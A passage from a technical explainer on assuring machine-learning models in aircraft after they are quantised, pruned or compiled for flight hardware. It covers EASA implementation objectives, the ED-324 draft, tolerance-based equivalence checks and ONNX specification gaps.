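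These errors add up when a neuron sums many products. Suppose a neuron multiplies 64 inputs, each between -1 and 1, by 64 weights and adds the results. If every weight is off by half a step, the sum can be off by as much as 64/255, or about 0.25. In a less extreme case, all the weights are 0.5 and all the inputs are 1, so the exact sum is 32 and the quantised weights give about 32.13. Quantising the inputs to the same precision too raises the worst-case error to about 0.50.

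Many of the errors usually cancel. If they were independent and evenly spread, the typical error from the weights would be at most about 0.018, roughly fourteen times smaller than the worst case. However, the rounding errors in the weights are the same on every flight, so an input whose pattern lines up with them will produce a large error every time.

The choice of range matters as much as the number of bits. A wide range makes the steps coarse, while a narrow one cuts off large values. Fusion can make the range harder to choose because it divides the weights by √(*v* + *e*), which may be small in one part of a layer. If a few weights grow to 10 as a result and the whole layer shares a range of −10 to 10, the step grows to 20/255, or about 0.078. A weight of 0.03 elsewhere in the layer rounds to zero.

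The weights are known in advance, but the values that pass between layers depend on the image. Engineers have three common ways to deal with this:

- In dynamic quantisation, the computer works out a new range for these values while processing each image. An unusually bright image gets a wider range, so its largest values survive. The extra work takes time and may cancel out the gain from integer arithmetic.
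- In static quantisation, the method in the earlier example of a low sun, engineers fix the ranges beforehand from sample data. This is faster, but the ranges may not suit an image unlike the sample.
- In quantisation-aware training, the training program imitates the rounding in the forward pass, so training can adjust the weights to compensate. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass usually treats it as if it were not there.

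The third method has an advantage for safety evidence as well as accuracy, because the model loses precision during training, before the team runs its tests. The measured error therefore already includes most of the loss. With the other two methods, the team may test a 32-bit model and then fly an 8-bit one. Cima and colleagues warn that quantising after training "fundamentally changes the model" and may invalidate properties the team established earlier.

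Geyer and colleagues at Airbus measured the change on two small public networks: ResNet18, which sorts photographs into categories, and a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They counted how often an 8-bit version of each network chose the same top category as the 32-bit reference. The two versions agreed 85.80% of the time for ResNet18 and 54.69% for the digit reader. The team's target was 100%, so they ruled out both 8-bit versions.

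These figures measure agreement with the reference, not accuracy, and an 8-bit model may be right in some cases where the reference is wrong. Agreement on digits is surprisingly low for such an easy task, possibly because of a defect in the ready-made quantised file or in how the team ran it. The experiment shows that a team cannot assume a quantised model is close to the original just because it came from a public collection or a standard tool, but it does not show that 8 bits are too few for every network.

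As an alternative, Geyer and colleagues tested fixed-point numbers, which are stored as integers with a fixed number of binary digits treated as the fraction. Adding integers is exact as long as the total fits in the available digits, so the order of additions no longer matters. Multiplication still requires rounding. They looked for the smallest number of fraction bits at which ResNet18 matched the reference on every test image. They also estimated its speed on one type of field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the customer configures.

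| Arithmetic | Rounding and summation | Fraction bits needed | Estimated images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | Each product to nearest | 13 | 1,106 |
| Fixed point | Only the final sum cut off | 18 | 553 |
| Fixed point | Each product cut off | 21 | 553 |
| Floating point | To nearest, ordinary summation | 13 | 243 |
| Floating point | To nearest, exact summation | 11 | 144 |

Cutting off the extra digits always moves a number towards zero, so the errors cancel less than they do with rounding to nearest. This difference alone raised the number of bits required from 13 to 21. Two flight computers could both use "16-bit fixed-point arithmetic" but give different classifications because they round differently.

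The speeds are estimated from the number of multiply-and-add units that fit on the chip, not measured on complete systems. A perfect match on the test images also does not guarantee a match on other images. The results still suggest that a flight computer can reproduce the reference classifications without full 32-bit arithmetic if engineers choose the number format and rounding carefully.

### Removing weights

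Pruning removes parts of the network that contribute little to its output. Engineers score the weights or filters, for instance by size, and delete those with the lowest scores. They then train the remaining network further to recover lost accuracy, and often repeat the cycle several times.

The average error may barely change. Cima and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Li and colleagues removed filters from two image classifiers, saving about 30% of the arithmetic in one setting. The first classifier's error went from 6.75% to 6.60%, and the second's from 6.96% to 6.94%. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the first classifier made 15 fewer mistakes overall. As with the platform term, the number of new mistakes it made cannot be determined from the average.

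Pruning also makes it difficult to trace the final model back to the original, because each round of training changes the remaining weights. Cima and colleagues compare pruning with the removal of dead code, the unreachable parts of a conventional program, but leave open whether the comparison holds under DO-178C. Unlike dead code, a small weight usually has a slight effect on the result.

In return, the smaller network needs less memory and power, and it may be easier to analyse mathematically. Cima and colleagues suggest doing any pruning that requires further training during the original training phase. That way, the network the team tests is already pruned.

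### Compiling for the target chip

A model compiler turns the graph into instructions for a particular chip. It determines where to keep each block of numbers in memory, how to divide the work among the parallel units, and what order to run it in. These choices affect rounding as well as speed. Some compilers also have "fast-math" settings, which increase speed by relaxing the rules of floating-point arithmetic.

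Comparing only the final outputs can show that something changed, but not where. One of ONNX's compilers comes with a script that runs the compiled model alongside a reference version and compares their results layer by layer. If the first nine layers agree and the tenth does not, engineers can start by examining the tenth. The method works only if the layers of the two versions still correspond, and they may not if the compiler has fused some of them.

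The effect of a fault in the compiled program can depend on the chip. In *Exploring Robustness of Image Recognition Models on Hardware Accelerators*, Louloudakis, Gibson and Cano inserted faults into models and ran them on several accelerators. Faults in conditional operations, which choose between two calculations, led to different results on different devices. Changes to layers, arithmetic types and inputs had consistent effects across devices, reducing performance by up to 99.8% or crashing the model.

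Engineers who test only on a development GPU may miss a fault that appears on the flight hardware. Running the program on several devices would help them find such faults, but not faults that have the same effect on every device. To find those, engineers need to compare the compiled program with the original model.

### Why accelerators are hard to assure

Daedalean's products required 2 to 5 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each camera, which suggested using a GPU or a similar accelerator. In an appendix to the report by Cima and colleagues, the company explains why it preferred FPGAs. The appendix gives the view of one developer with its own product, and it dates from 2021, so some details of chips and vendor support may have changed.

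Developers can usually get an installation manual from a GPU maker under a confidentiality agreement, but not the equivalent of a full data sheet. Under aviation guidance, an applicant should assess a chip's known defects, but vendors often fix these in a new driver without saying so, or leave them unfixed. Daedalean partly reverse-engineered one open-source driver but could not get the information it needed to finish, even after signing the necessary agreements.

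Some of the software that runs on a GPU is also secret. NVIDIA publishes an intermediate instruction language for its GPUs, but proprietary software translates it into the instructions that the chip executes, and the translation may depend on the hardware. Other GPUs also run hidden software, such as the roughly 650 kilobytes of binary code that AMD's Polaris 11 chip loads to control power management, scheduling and other functions. A developer can test the outputs of such a chip but cannot inspect every step that produces them.

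Scheduling is a further difficulty. AMC 20-193, the European guidance on multi-core processors (still a draft when Daedalean wrote), assumes that software tasks stay on the cores assigned to them at start-up. A GPU has far more small tasks than cores and assigns them to cores as it runs. Its cores also share caches and other memory, so one task can delay another. The GPU can slow the main processor too, because both use the same connection to the main memory.

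It is hard to establish the worst-case execution time, the longest the program can take to process an image, because modern chips change their voltage and clock speed in response to temperature and load. Manufacturers also sell large chips with faulty regions switched off, and data must travel around those regions. Two GPUs of the same model may therefore take different times to process the same image.

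Compiler optimisation can also slow inference, by up to 81% in the *DeltaNN* experiments. A system that processes six images a second has about 167 milliseconds for each one. If an image normally takes 100 milliseconds, an 81% slowdown raises that to 181, and the system falls behind even if every label is correct.

Daedalean considers it possible, but hard, to model the timing of the programs that a neural network runs on a GPU. The cores in one group run the same program on different data, almost in step, and a network uses only a small number of such programs, so engineers can measure them systematically to build the model. The company would have to repeat much of this work for each new generation of chips. GPU makers replace their designs every few years, while an aircraft type can stay in service for decades.

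An FPGA gives the developer much more control than a GPU. The developer can inspect the logic, fix the order of operations and decide how the chip uses its memory. However, there is more to verify, because a flexible network processor on an FPGA needs its own circuits, instruction set and compiler. These may have no other users, whereas many other customers have used the parts of a GPU that the developer cannot inspect.

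## What the guidance requires when a model is moved to the operating hardware

A developer has to show that the model still works as tested after the move, whether the new hardware is an FPGA or a GPU. In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA divides this task into thirteen objectives. LM-15 closes the learning phase, and IMP-01 to IMP-12 cover the implementation and the checks that follow it. Most of the objectives come with "anticipated means of compliance", which are EASA's suggestions for meeting them.

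### Describing the model and setting the requirements

Under LM-15, the applicant captures a description of the final model, and under IMP-02, the applicant validates it. Programmers and chip designers build from this description, much as they would from a detailed design in a conventional project.

An imprecise description allows the same faults that occur when a model is converted between frameworks. For example, if the description specifies batch normalisation but omits the small constant added to the variance, two programmers may choose different values. Both programs would match the description, but at most one could match the trained model. Issue 2 does not prescribe the description's format or level of detail, so the applicant has to decide how much detail is enough.

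IMP-01 covers the requirements for the implementation. EASA lists the expected performance on the test set, data processing, model conversion and optimisation, and computing resources, including memory, delay and worst-case execution time. It also lists the tolerances for comparing the inference model's outputs with the trained model's. EASA gives no figures for these tolerances because a suitable tolerance depends on the function.

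Suppose a landing system is allowed to misplace the start of the runway by up to 10 metres, and the trained model's largest error in the tests is 8 metres. If the inference model's estimate never differs from the trained model's by more than 2 metres, its error on the same images cannot exceed 8 + 2 = 10 metres. If the two estimates could differ by 3 metres, the error could reach 11 metres, which is over the limit.

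A detector that reports a runway at scores above 0.5 needs a different calculation. With a tolerance of 0.01 on the score, the inference model's answer can differ from the trained model's only for images that the trained model scored between 0.49 and 0.51. If 12 of the 2,000 test images fall in that range, the inference model can miss at most 12 more runways than the trained model, and a measured error of 2.0% can rise to at most 2.6%. The team can count these images before writing any flight code.

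Implementation also creates new requirements, which under IMP-03 the applicant should pass back to the system engineers and the safety assessment. For example, if the chosen chip needs 100 milliseconds to process each image, the position estimate is always at least 100 milliseconds old. At an approach speed of 70 metres per second, the aircraft moves 7 metres in that time, and only the designers of the whole landing system can judge whether that matters.

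### Deciding which transformations are allowed

Under IMP-04, the applicant identifies every conversion and optimisation after training, along with the tools and hardware that perform it, and validates its effect on the model's behaviour and performance. EASA suggests that, for each step, the applicant confirm it expects no impact on behaviour, and record and validate any assumptions or limitations.

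Predicting a step's impact without testing it is a weak form of validation. An engineer relying on the ONNX Optimizer's description of each pass would have expected no impact, but the tool altered about a quarter of the models that Louloudakis and Rajan tested. Comparing each model's outputs before and after every step would have exposed many of these faults.

During implementation, EASA allows only optimisations that leave the model's behaviour and performance unchanged, within the tolerances. Any other optimisation belongs to the learning phase, where objective LM-06 requires the applicant to document it and assess its effect. The tests of the trained model then cover that effect.

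EASA's examples do not clearly separate the two groups. Pruning and quantisation appear under LM-06, while fixed-point number formats and Winograd's method for convolutions appear among the optimisations allowed during implementation. But using a fixed-point format with few digits is also quantisation. The tolerance is a better test of what is allowed than the name of the technique. In the experiments by Geyer and colleagues, for example, a format with 16 fraction bits would have passed if the chip rounded each product to the nearest value and failed if it cut off the extra digits.

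Under this rule, teams benefit from choosing their hardware early. If a team knows that the flight computer handles only 8-bit numbers, it can quantise the model before using the test set, and then test the 8-bit version. If it discovers the limit during implementation, it has to return to the learning phase and verify the changed model again, perhaps with a new test set.

### Building the software and hardware

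Under IMP-05, the construction work follows ordinary development assurance. EASA expects its existing acceptable means of compliance to cover most of it: AMC 20-115D for software (which recognises DO-178C), AMC 20-152A for electronic hardware (which recognises DO-254) and AMC 20-193 for multi-core processors. EASA adds that the software guidance may need a supplement on problems specific to learned models, such as memory management.

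The hardware guidance covers FPGAs and custom-made chips, but not the peculiarities of GPUs and other AI accelerators. EASA says such chips will need specific guidance, which still has to be developed. An applicant that wants to use a GPU in flight therefore has to agree on the method with EASA during its own project. This is another reason to prefer FPGAs, in addition to the technical ones Daedalean gave.

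Ordinary software assurance can show that the program implements the description captured under LM-15, but not that the description matches the trained model. An error in the description therefore passes into code that is fully traceable and correctly implements that description.

### Checking the implemented model

Under IMP-06, the applicant lists the model properties that should survive the move to the operating hardware and verifies that no transformation has harmed them. EASA says the applicant could do this by analysing the implementation, checking that the same test data still gives the same results, or using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about the model or program. It expects applicants to need specialised methods of this kind.

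If the only property the applicant lists is average error, an inference model can satisfy the objective even if it misses runways that the trained model detects. A stricter team would also list agreement between the two models on each image, or on the images that matter most to the safety assessment.

Under IMP-07, the applicant compares the hardware and software used for training with those used to verify the inference model, and assesses whether the differences could affect behaviour or performance. EASA gives differences in mathematical libraries and machine-learning frameworks as examples. The wording does not require the verification platform to be the flight computer. If a team verifies the inference model on a desktop emulator, a literal reading of IMP-07 covers the move from the training computer to the emulator, but later tests have to cover the move from the emulator to the aircraft.

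The next objectives repeat measurements that the team has already made on the trained model. Not every measurement has a counterpart:

| What the team verifies | Trained model | Inference model |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the test set | LM-09 | IMP-08 |
| Behaviour against the requirements | LM-10 | IMP-11 |
| Stability of the learning algorithm when training data or settings change | LM-11 | None |
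| Stability of the model under small input changes | LM-12 | IMP-09 |
| Robustness in adverse conditions | LM-13 | IMP-10 |
| Generalisation bounds | LM-14 | None |
| Completeness of the verification | LM-16 | IMP-12 |

Under IMP-08, the team runs the test set on the inference model, explains any difference from the trained model's score and reports the result to the safety assessment. If the trained model missed 40 runways and the inference model misses 42, the team has to find out why. Rounding near the decision threshold might be an adequate explanation, but the team would have to fix a wrongly padded convolution.

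IMP-09 covers small disturbances, such as sensor noise, across the whole ODD, while IMP-10 covers adverse conditions, such as snow and fog, and inputs from outside the ODD. For the trained model, EASA also suggests adversarial test cases, which are inputs that engineers construct to make the model fail, but it does not repeat this suggestion under IMP-10. A careful team would still run these tests, because quantisation can move the points at which a model's output changes.

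IMP-11 extends testing to the rest of the ML constituent, including the processing of inputs and outputs. EASA asks for tests against the requirements in at least two settings: with the constituent running on its target platform, and with it in its subsystem, realistically connected to other equipment and to the sensors that feed it. Tests on the platform alone can reveal that the program runs out of memory or time, but not that the camera sends its colour channels in a different order from the stored images or drops a frame when it is hot. Tests with the sensors can reveal these faults, but they can run only as fast as the camera takes images, and they need a scene to photograph.

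Finally, under IMP-12, the applicant should confirm that the verification is complete by checking the test procedures and results, justifying discrepancies, and making sure that the verification covers every requirement and the performance evaluation covers every pair of ODD parameters. An ODD with six parameters, each divided into three ranges, has 15 pairs of parameters with nine combinations of ranges per pair, or 135 pairings, compared with 3⁶ = 729 combinations of all six parameters.

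Pair coverage is a modest requirement, because each image includes 15 pairings and a few dozen well-chosen images could include all 135. The test set might then contain a low sun with a wet runway, a low sun with a steep bank, and a wet runway with a steep bank, but no image with all three. EASA also holds that a team can complete its verification of the datasets only after it has satisfactorily verified the inference model on the target platform.

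### Comparing the models or repeating the verification

Under Issue 2, the team can do most of its verification on either the training computer or the target platform. It can verify the trained model thoroughly on the training computer and then show that the move preserved the model's properties, for which the analysis of platform differences under IMP-07 is essential. EASA waives IMP-07 if the team instead carries out "the complete verification of the ML model properties" with the inference model on the target platform, because the results already include the effects of the flight computer's libraries and circuits.

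The waiver does not cover IMP-06, though matching results from the flight computer would supply much of the evidence for it. IMP-08 to IMP-10 apply in either case, so even a team that relies on comparison has to test the inference model. A full repetition saves the work of predicting how a different library or chip might alter the results. It saves the most on GPUs, where such predictions are less practical than on an FPGA.

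Computing time is less of an obstacle to full repetition than the low throughput of flight computers might suggest. At the traffic detector's speed of six images a second, a million test images take about 46 hours. If the team also runs ten noisy copies of every image to examine stability, the resulting 11 million images take about 21 days on one flight computer, or a little over five days on four working in parallel.

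Supplying the images takes more effort. An uncompressed 12-megapixel colour image, with one byte per pixel for each of three colours, takes up 36 megabytes, so a million take up 36 terabytes. The test equipment has to deliver 216 megabytes a second through an interface designed for cameras. The team also has to repeat the run whenever a new compiler version or a bug fix changes the program. A project that can afford to collect and label a million images can probably afford this work too.

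Some evidence cannot be repeated on the flight computer at any price:

- Evidence about training concerns a process that the flight computer cannot perform, because it has no backward pass. To examine the stability of the learning algorithm, for example, engineers change the training data or the random starting weights and train the model again. The same applies to the training curves and the evidence that training is reproducible.
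- Engineers often find adversarial inputs by using the backward pass to calculate which change to an image would do most harm. They can replay the resulting images on the flight computer. But those images exploit the weaknesses of the trained model, and the inference model may have others.
- A proof about the trained model applies to the function and the arithmetic that the proof assumes. If engineers then quantise the model, they have to prove the property again for the quantised version or show that the original proof allows for the difference.
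- A generalisation bound that depends on the training data or the complexity of the model also comes from the development side. The team can recalculate a bound based only on test results, using the scores from the flight computer.

Repeating the tests can also make the test set unfit for the final assessment. Suppose the inference model scores badly on the flight computer, and the engineers adjust the quantisation ranges until the score improves. They have then used the test images to choose a setting, so the final score partly reflects a chance fit to those images. The engineers should make such adjustments with other data and keep the test set for the finished program.

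EASA distinguishes a purchased trained model, which the buyer still has to convert, from a purchased inference model, which the supplier has already verified on a target platform. For a purchased inference model, EASA drops IMP-01 to IMP-05 and most of the tests of the trained model, but keeps IMP-06 to IMP-11. The buyer may have no trained model to compare it with. The properties for IMP-06 then have to come from the supplier's documents or the buyer's own requirements, and thorough tests on the target are the more natural source of evidence.

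### When the training environment needs qualification

Tool qualification means showing that a software tool is reliable enough for a developer to depend on its output. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies what it produces. Developers seldom qualify compilers, for instance, because they test the compiled program.

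EASA applies similar reasoning to the training environment in objective LM-03. The applicant documents the credit it seeks from that environment, meaning the evidence it wants the regulator to count towards approval, and qualifies the environment accordingly. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that qualification is necessary if the applicant wants to claim that the training process reliably produces a safe model. They say the preferred approach is to rely on the training environment as little as possible and concentrate on the fixed inference model.

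Suppose a faulty GPU driver miscalculates some of the gradients in the backward pass. The weights will be worse than they could have been, but a sound test of the finished model measures the effect on performance, so the team does not need to prove that the driver was correct. However, if the team also tests the trained model on the GPU and carries the results over to the aircraft by comparison, an error in the forward pass could distort the evidence.

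Qualifying a whole training environment would be a huge task because frameworks such as TensorFlow are so large. This is a strong practical reason to test on the target hardware. The assurance case usually still depends on some development tools, however, because the flight computer's outputs have to go back to a development computer for scoring.

In a hypothetical example, a scoring program skips files that it cannot open, and 100 of 2,000 test images, all taken at dusk, are in the wrong format. The detector misses 28 runways in the other 1,900 images and 30 in the dusk images. The program reports an error rate of 28/1,900, or 1.5%, but the true rate for the test set is 58/2,000, or 2.9%. Running the detector on the flight computer does not correct this. The team has to qualify the scoring program or check its results independently, for instance with a second program that other engineers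 wrote. Either is far easier than qualifying a training framework.

IMP-04 requires the applicant to identify converters and optimisers, but not to qualify them. If the team verifies the converted model thoroughly, it has little need to qualify the converter. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA similarly said that an AI-based tool that an aviation organisation uses in its own work may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs.

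### What the newer drafts change

EASA has published two drafts since Issue 2, and new projects should check them before using the older objective numbers in a certification plan. NPA 2025-07 is more general. In *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade magazine article, the regulatory team at the training company CAE describes it as a set of high-level, technology-neutral requirements. EASA told the magazine that the draft initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not permit learning during operation. Developers must introduce updated models through a controlled and documented process.

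These points are consistent with Issue 2, in which EASA initially accepts only ML constituents that contain no items at level A or B. The developer still freezes a model on one computer and installs it on another, which is the situation the implementation objectives address.

Proposed Issue 03, from June 2026, is more like Issue 2. EASA's announcement lists Level 3 applications, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI as additions, and does not mention changes to individual implementation objectives. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay published a day after the draft and covering its opening chapters, reports that EASA has kept the W-shaped process, with implementation in the second V. The essay calls the unit under assurance an "AI constituent", a broader name that fits a document that now includes systems built on explicit knowledge as well as learned ones.

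The essay also describes a change that would let EASA lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions or below a set minimum. In Issue 2, EASA rules out assurance level reductions for items within an ML constituent and adjusts its objectives to the assurance level. A lower level could therefore reduce the evidence an applicant needs and the work of moving a model to new hardware, though the draft may change after the consultation.

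### The handover in draft ED-324

The draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, has to connect the design of a model with existing standards for software and hardware items. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, a 2025 conference paper by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, outlines how it does this. The draft's section 5 covers the design of the model, from requirements and data to training and verification. Section 6 divides implementation into three processes: developing an architecture for the implemented constituent, building and verifying its items, and integrating and verifying the whole.

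DO-178C and DO-254 still apply, unchanged, to the items. Bezzecchi and colleagues, describing a draft still under revision, add two conditions. Before item development begins, the team must ensure that mapping the trained model onto the actual system or software architecture preserves its performance characteristics. After integration, the team must assess how faithfully the implementation reproduces the trained model, because nobody can verify this at the level of individual items.

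De Cacqueray and colleagues describe a hypothetical system for aerial refuelling that finds an approaching F-15 or F-16 in images from the tanker's cameras. One step shrinks each image, a neural network draws a box around the aircraft, and a final step converts the box to the coordinates of the original image. If engineers put the network on an FPGA and write the other two steps as software, the FPGA falls under DO-254 and the software under DO-178C, and neither item contains the complete function that the team trained and tested.

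Suppose also that the first step shrinks the image by a factor of four. The FPGA may place the edges of a box up to half a pixel from where the trained model puts them, and the final step may add half a pixel when it rounds to whole numbers. Each item meets its own requirement, but together they can shift the box by 4 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5 pixels in the original image.

In the refuelling example, a box's score is the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. A box counts as correct if its score reaches a threshold, and the test uses ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. If the trained model's box was perfect and the implementation shifts it by 2.5 pixels both sideways and vertically, the box for a nearby aircraft measuring 100 by 100 pixels still scores 0.91 and passes nine thresholds. The box for a distant aircraft measuring 20 by 20 pixels scores 0.62 and passes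 only three. Testing either item would not reveal this loss unless the item's requirements accounted for the combined effect.

Issue 2 has a similar safeguard in IMP-11, but it places the full test set earlier, under IMP-08, before the inference model is integrated into the constituent. A team could therefore run its million images on the network alone and only a smaller set of requirements-based tests on the complete constituent. If fidelity were assessed after integration, as in the draft standard, the comparison would cover the complete chain from camera image to final box.

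The first edition will apply only to items at levels C and D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B.

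## Showing that the implemented model computes the same function

Under EASA's objective IMP-06, an applicant has to show that the trained model's properties still hold on the operating hardware. Because different computers round differently, the inference model rarely computes exactly the same function as the trained model, so the applicant usually can't argue that anything true of one is true of the other. The applicant therefore has to choose a looser standard than exact equality and show that it is strict enough for the property in question.

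### Four standards of sameness

| Standard | Condition | What carries over from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-exact output | Every output has the same bits, on every input | Every property of the trained model as it runs |
| Output within a tolerance | No score differs by more than *e*, on any input | Claims about the size of errors, with a margin that depends on *e* |
| Same decision | Both models give the same final answer, on every input | Claims that depend only on the answer |
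| Same average score | Both models have the same error rate on a dataset | The error rate on that dataset |

Matching average scores is the weakest standard for showing that two models compute the same function. Suppose a trained classifier and its implemented version each classify 99% of 10,000 images correctly, so each makes 100 mistakes. They could give the same wrong answers on the same images and never disagree, or they could make their mistakes on entirely different images and disagree on 200.

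A tolerance on the scores guarantees the same decision only if the winning class leads by more than twice the tolerance. Let the trained model's top two scores be *a* and *b*, and suppose no score changes by more than *e*. The top score is then at least *a* − *e* and the other at most *b* + *e*, so the lead is at least *a* − *b* − 2*e*, which is positive only if *a* − *b* is greater than 2*e*. With a tolerance of 0.01, scores of 0.60 and 0.57 keep their order, but 0.60 and 0.59 could become 0.59 and 0.60. A runway detector with a fixed threshold needs only half this margin, because only its score can change.

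Two models can also make the same decision with very different scores. A drop in score from 0.95 to 0.55 does not matter if the system uses only the winning class, but it may matter if later software gives more weight to confident detections. The right standard for comparing the models therefore depends on how the rest of the system uses the output.

Bit-exactness is the easiest standard to check, because a program only has to compare two sets of bits, but achieving it can depend on undocumented settings. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), researchers tried to rebuild the compressed weights of public language models. For one 4-bit model with 335 blocks of weights, the publicly documented settings reproduced 140 blocks on an ARM processor. Adding the number format of each block raised the total to 193. All 335 matched only when the researchers also stopped the compiler from merging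 multiplications and additions into single instructions.

Integer arithmetic makes bit-exactness much easier to achieve. *SNN-MLIR* (2026) describes a compiler for spiking networks, whose neurons exchange pulses. An 8-bit version of one network gave identical results on a desktop processor and a small embedded chip. Both differed from the floating-point reference in the same 83 of 20,000 output values. Desktop test results for the 8-bit version would therefore hold exactly on the chip, but results for the floating-point version would not.

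### A description that links the two models

The draft standard ED-324 links the trained model to the inference model through a Machine Learning Model Description (MLMD). In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research centre ONERA explain how engineers could write an MLMD and check an implementation against it.

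The MLMD omits everything that only training needs, such as the loss function. It describes the model as a graph and must unambiguously define each operation and the rules for combining operations. Programmers then build the inference model from it. Valot and colleagues call the result the target model and treat the hardware, the software platform and its configuration as part of it, since any of these can alter the output.

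They distinguish four levels of detail, each of which adds to the one before:

| Level | What the description specifies | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical operations and their connections | Number formats |
| 1 | Number formats, and what happens when a result does not fit | The order of additions |
| 2 | The order of every elementary operation, and the approximations for functions such as exponentials | How the chip carries out each operation |
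| 3 | The use of registers, memory and arithmetic units, and the rounding rule | Nothing: the output is bit-exact |

The difference between levels 2 and 3 can be surprisingly large. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.61. If it rounds the product first, it gets 5.61 − 5.61 = 0. A chip that multiplies and adds in a single instruction rounds only the final result and gets −0.0012.

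To reach level 3, a team would have to fully reproduce one particular version of a training framework, and frameworks change regularly. Valot and colleagues note that an earlier project tried bit-accurate replication for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system and found it costly, and they propose a tolerance instead.

### Setting the tolerance from the requirements

Valot and colleagues define semantics preservation in terms of the requirements. If the trained model stays within the limit for every performance measure, the inference model must too. Cima and colleagues had mentioned this kind of condition on properties as an alternative to comparing outputs point by point.

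For each measure *M* with an upper limit *R*, the team sets aside a budget *g* for implementation errors and finds a tolerance ε such that:

if *M*(trained) ≤ *R* − *g*, and no output changes by more than ε, then *M*(inference) ≤ *R*

For the average absolute error, *g* equals ε, because changing every output by at most ε cannot raise the average error by more than ε. One of the team's two test cases, a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, had an average absolute error of 0.053 and a limit of 0.07, which left a tolerance of 0.017. Each measure gives its own tolerance, and the smallest one applies.

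For the weight estimator, the smallest tolerance came from *R*², the share of the variation in the true values that the model accounts for. The network scored 0.841 and needed at least 0.83, and Valot and colleagues calculated a tolerance of 0.008. However, their formula allows too large a tolerance because it assumes that implementation errors of up to ε raise the mean squared error by at most ε² + 2ε|*B*|, where *B* is the model's average signed error.

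This formula can fail with only two samples. If the trained model's errors are +1 and −1, *B* is zero and the mean squared error is 1. If the implementation shifts the outputs by +0.1 and −0.1, the errors become +1.1 and −1.1, and the mean squared error rises to 1.21, above the formula's limit of 1.01. Replacing |*B*| with the average absolute error gives a safe limit, which here is 1 + 0.01 + 0.2 = 1.21. With the published figures, this correction reduces the tolerance to about 0.003 for both the weight estimator and the second test case, a network that estimates loads on the aircraft.

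The largest differences that Valot and colleagues measured between the trained and implemented models were:

| Implementation | Weight estimator | Load estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, generated C code on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits | 0.02 | 0.01 |
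| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Only the first row comes from embedded hardware; the team simulated the other formats on a server. The 32-bit code passes by a factor of thousands under either formula. The correction matters for the 16-bit floating-point weight estimator, which passed comfortably at 0.008 but is right at the limit at 0.003. The team's other verdicts stay the same.

Checking the tolerance requires no labels, because the team only compares the two models' outputs. The team could therefore use many unlabelled images, including noisy ones and ones from the edges of the ODD. Valot and colleagues used the labelled test inputs for simplicity, and acknowledge that they have not proved the tolerance holds on other inputs. They also criticise objective IMP-08 for relying on the test set, which may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for verifying an implementation.

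### What ONNX leaves open

Valot and colleagues wrote their MLMDs in ONNX because the major training frameworks support it, but they found that ONNX's definitions of some operations lack critical details. ONNX also records each value's number format without defining what happens when a result falls outside that format's range, so it does not reach level 1.

Convolution shows how much the wording matters. ONNX has an automatic "same" setting for adding zeros at the edges. An older version of *Conv*, the reference page for the operation, defined this setting as producing an output the same size as the input. For the earlier row of four pixels and a filter that moves two places at a time, a literal reading requires two zeros in front and three behind, which gives 1, 6, 7, 0.

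In version 11, *Conv* instead sets the output size to the input size divided by the step, rounded up, which is two and requires one zero of padding. One variant of the setting puts the zero at the end, which gives the earlier TensorFlow result, and the other puts it at the beginning, which gives the PyTorch result. The newer text removes the ambiguity only if the programmer knows which version applies.

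Such revisions are common. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) reports 18 versions of the operator set by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates. An MLMD in ONNX therefore has to state its operator-set version.

Even the newer text does not determine every bit of the output. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX does not prescribe the order of arithmetic operations, so the same file can give different results on different platforms.

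A clear definition also helps only if the tools follow it. In September 2026, a user reported that an embedded converter ignored the setting that spaces out a filter's inputs (DatTran, 2026, *X-CUBE-AI 10.2.1 / ST Edge AI Core 2.2.0*). In the report's example, the output should have 80 values, but by the report's formula the converter would produce 86. Nobody had replied to the report, so it is weak evidence about the tool, but a better standard alone would not prevent the fault it describes.

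### SONNX and the NNEF proposal

The ONNX community has set up a working group, SONNX (Safe ONNX), to write a stricter profile for safety-related systems. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) described the group as "still embryonic" in January 2025. Its members include Airbus, Thales, ONERA and the Portuguese company Critical Software. In *SONNX*, a talk at a 2026 design conference, Jenn said the group wants to meet industrial and safety needs without diverging from the ONNX standard.

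By 2026 the group had its first formal results. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a public code repository that accompanies a conference paper, covers a subset of operations, including addition and the sigmoid function. For each operation, the researchers write an informal specification in words, formulas and examples. They then write two formal versions in Why3, a program-verification tool. The abstract version defines the operation mathematically, and the concrete version gives the steps for computing it on data structures that a C program can use. They prove that the concrete version implements the abstract one, and extract C code from the concrete version.

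Operations also have to run in a valid order. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes a second 2026 paper, which deals with whole graphs. The researchers leave the order of execution open at the abstract level, then prove that a concrete implementation always gives the same result and that the result is correct.

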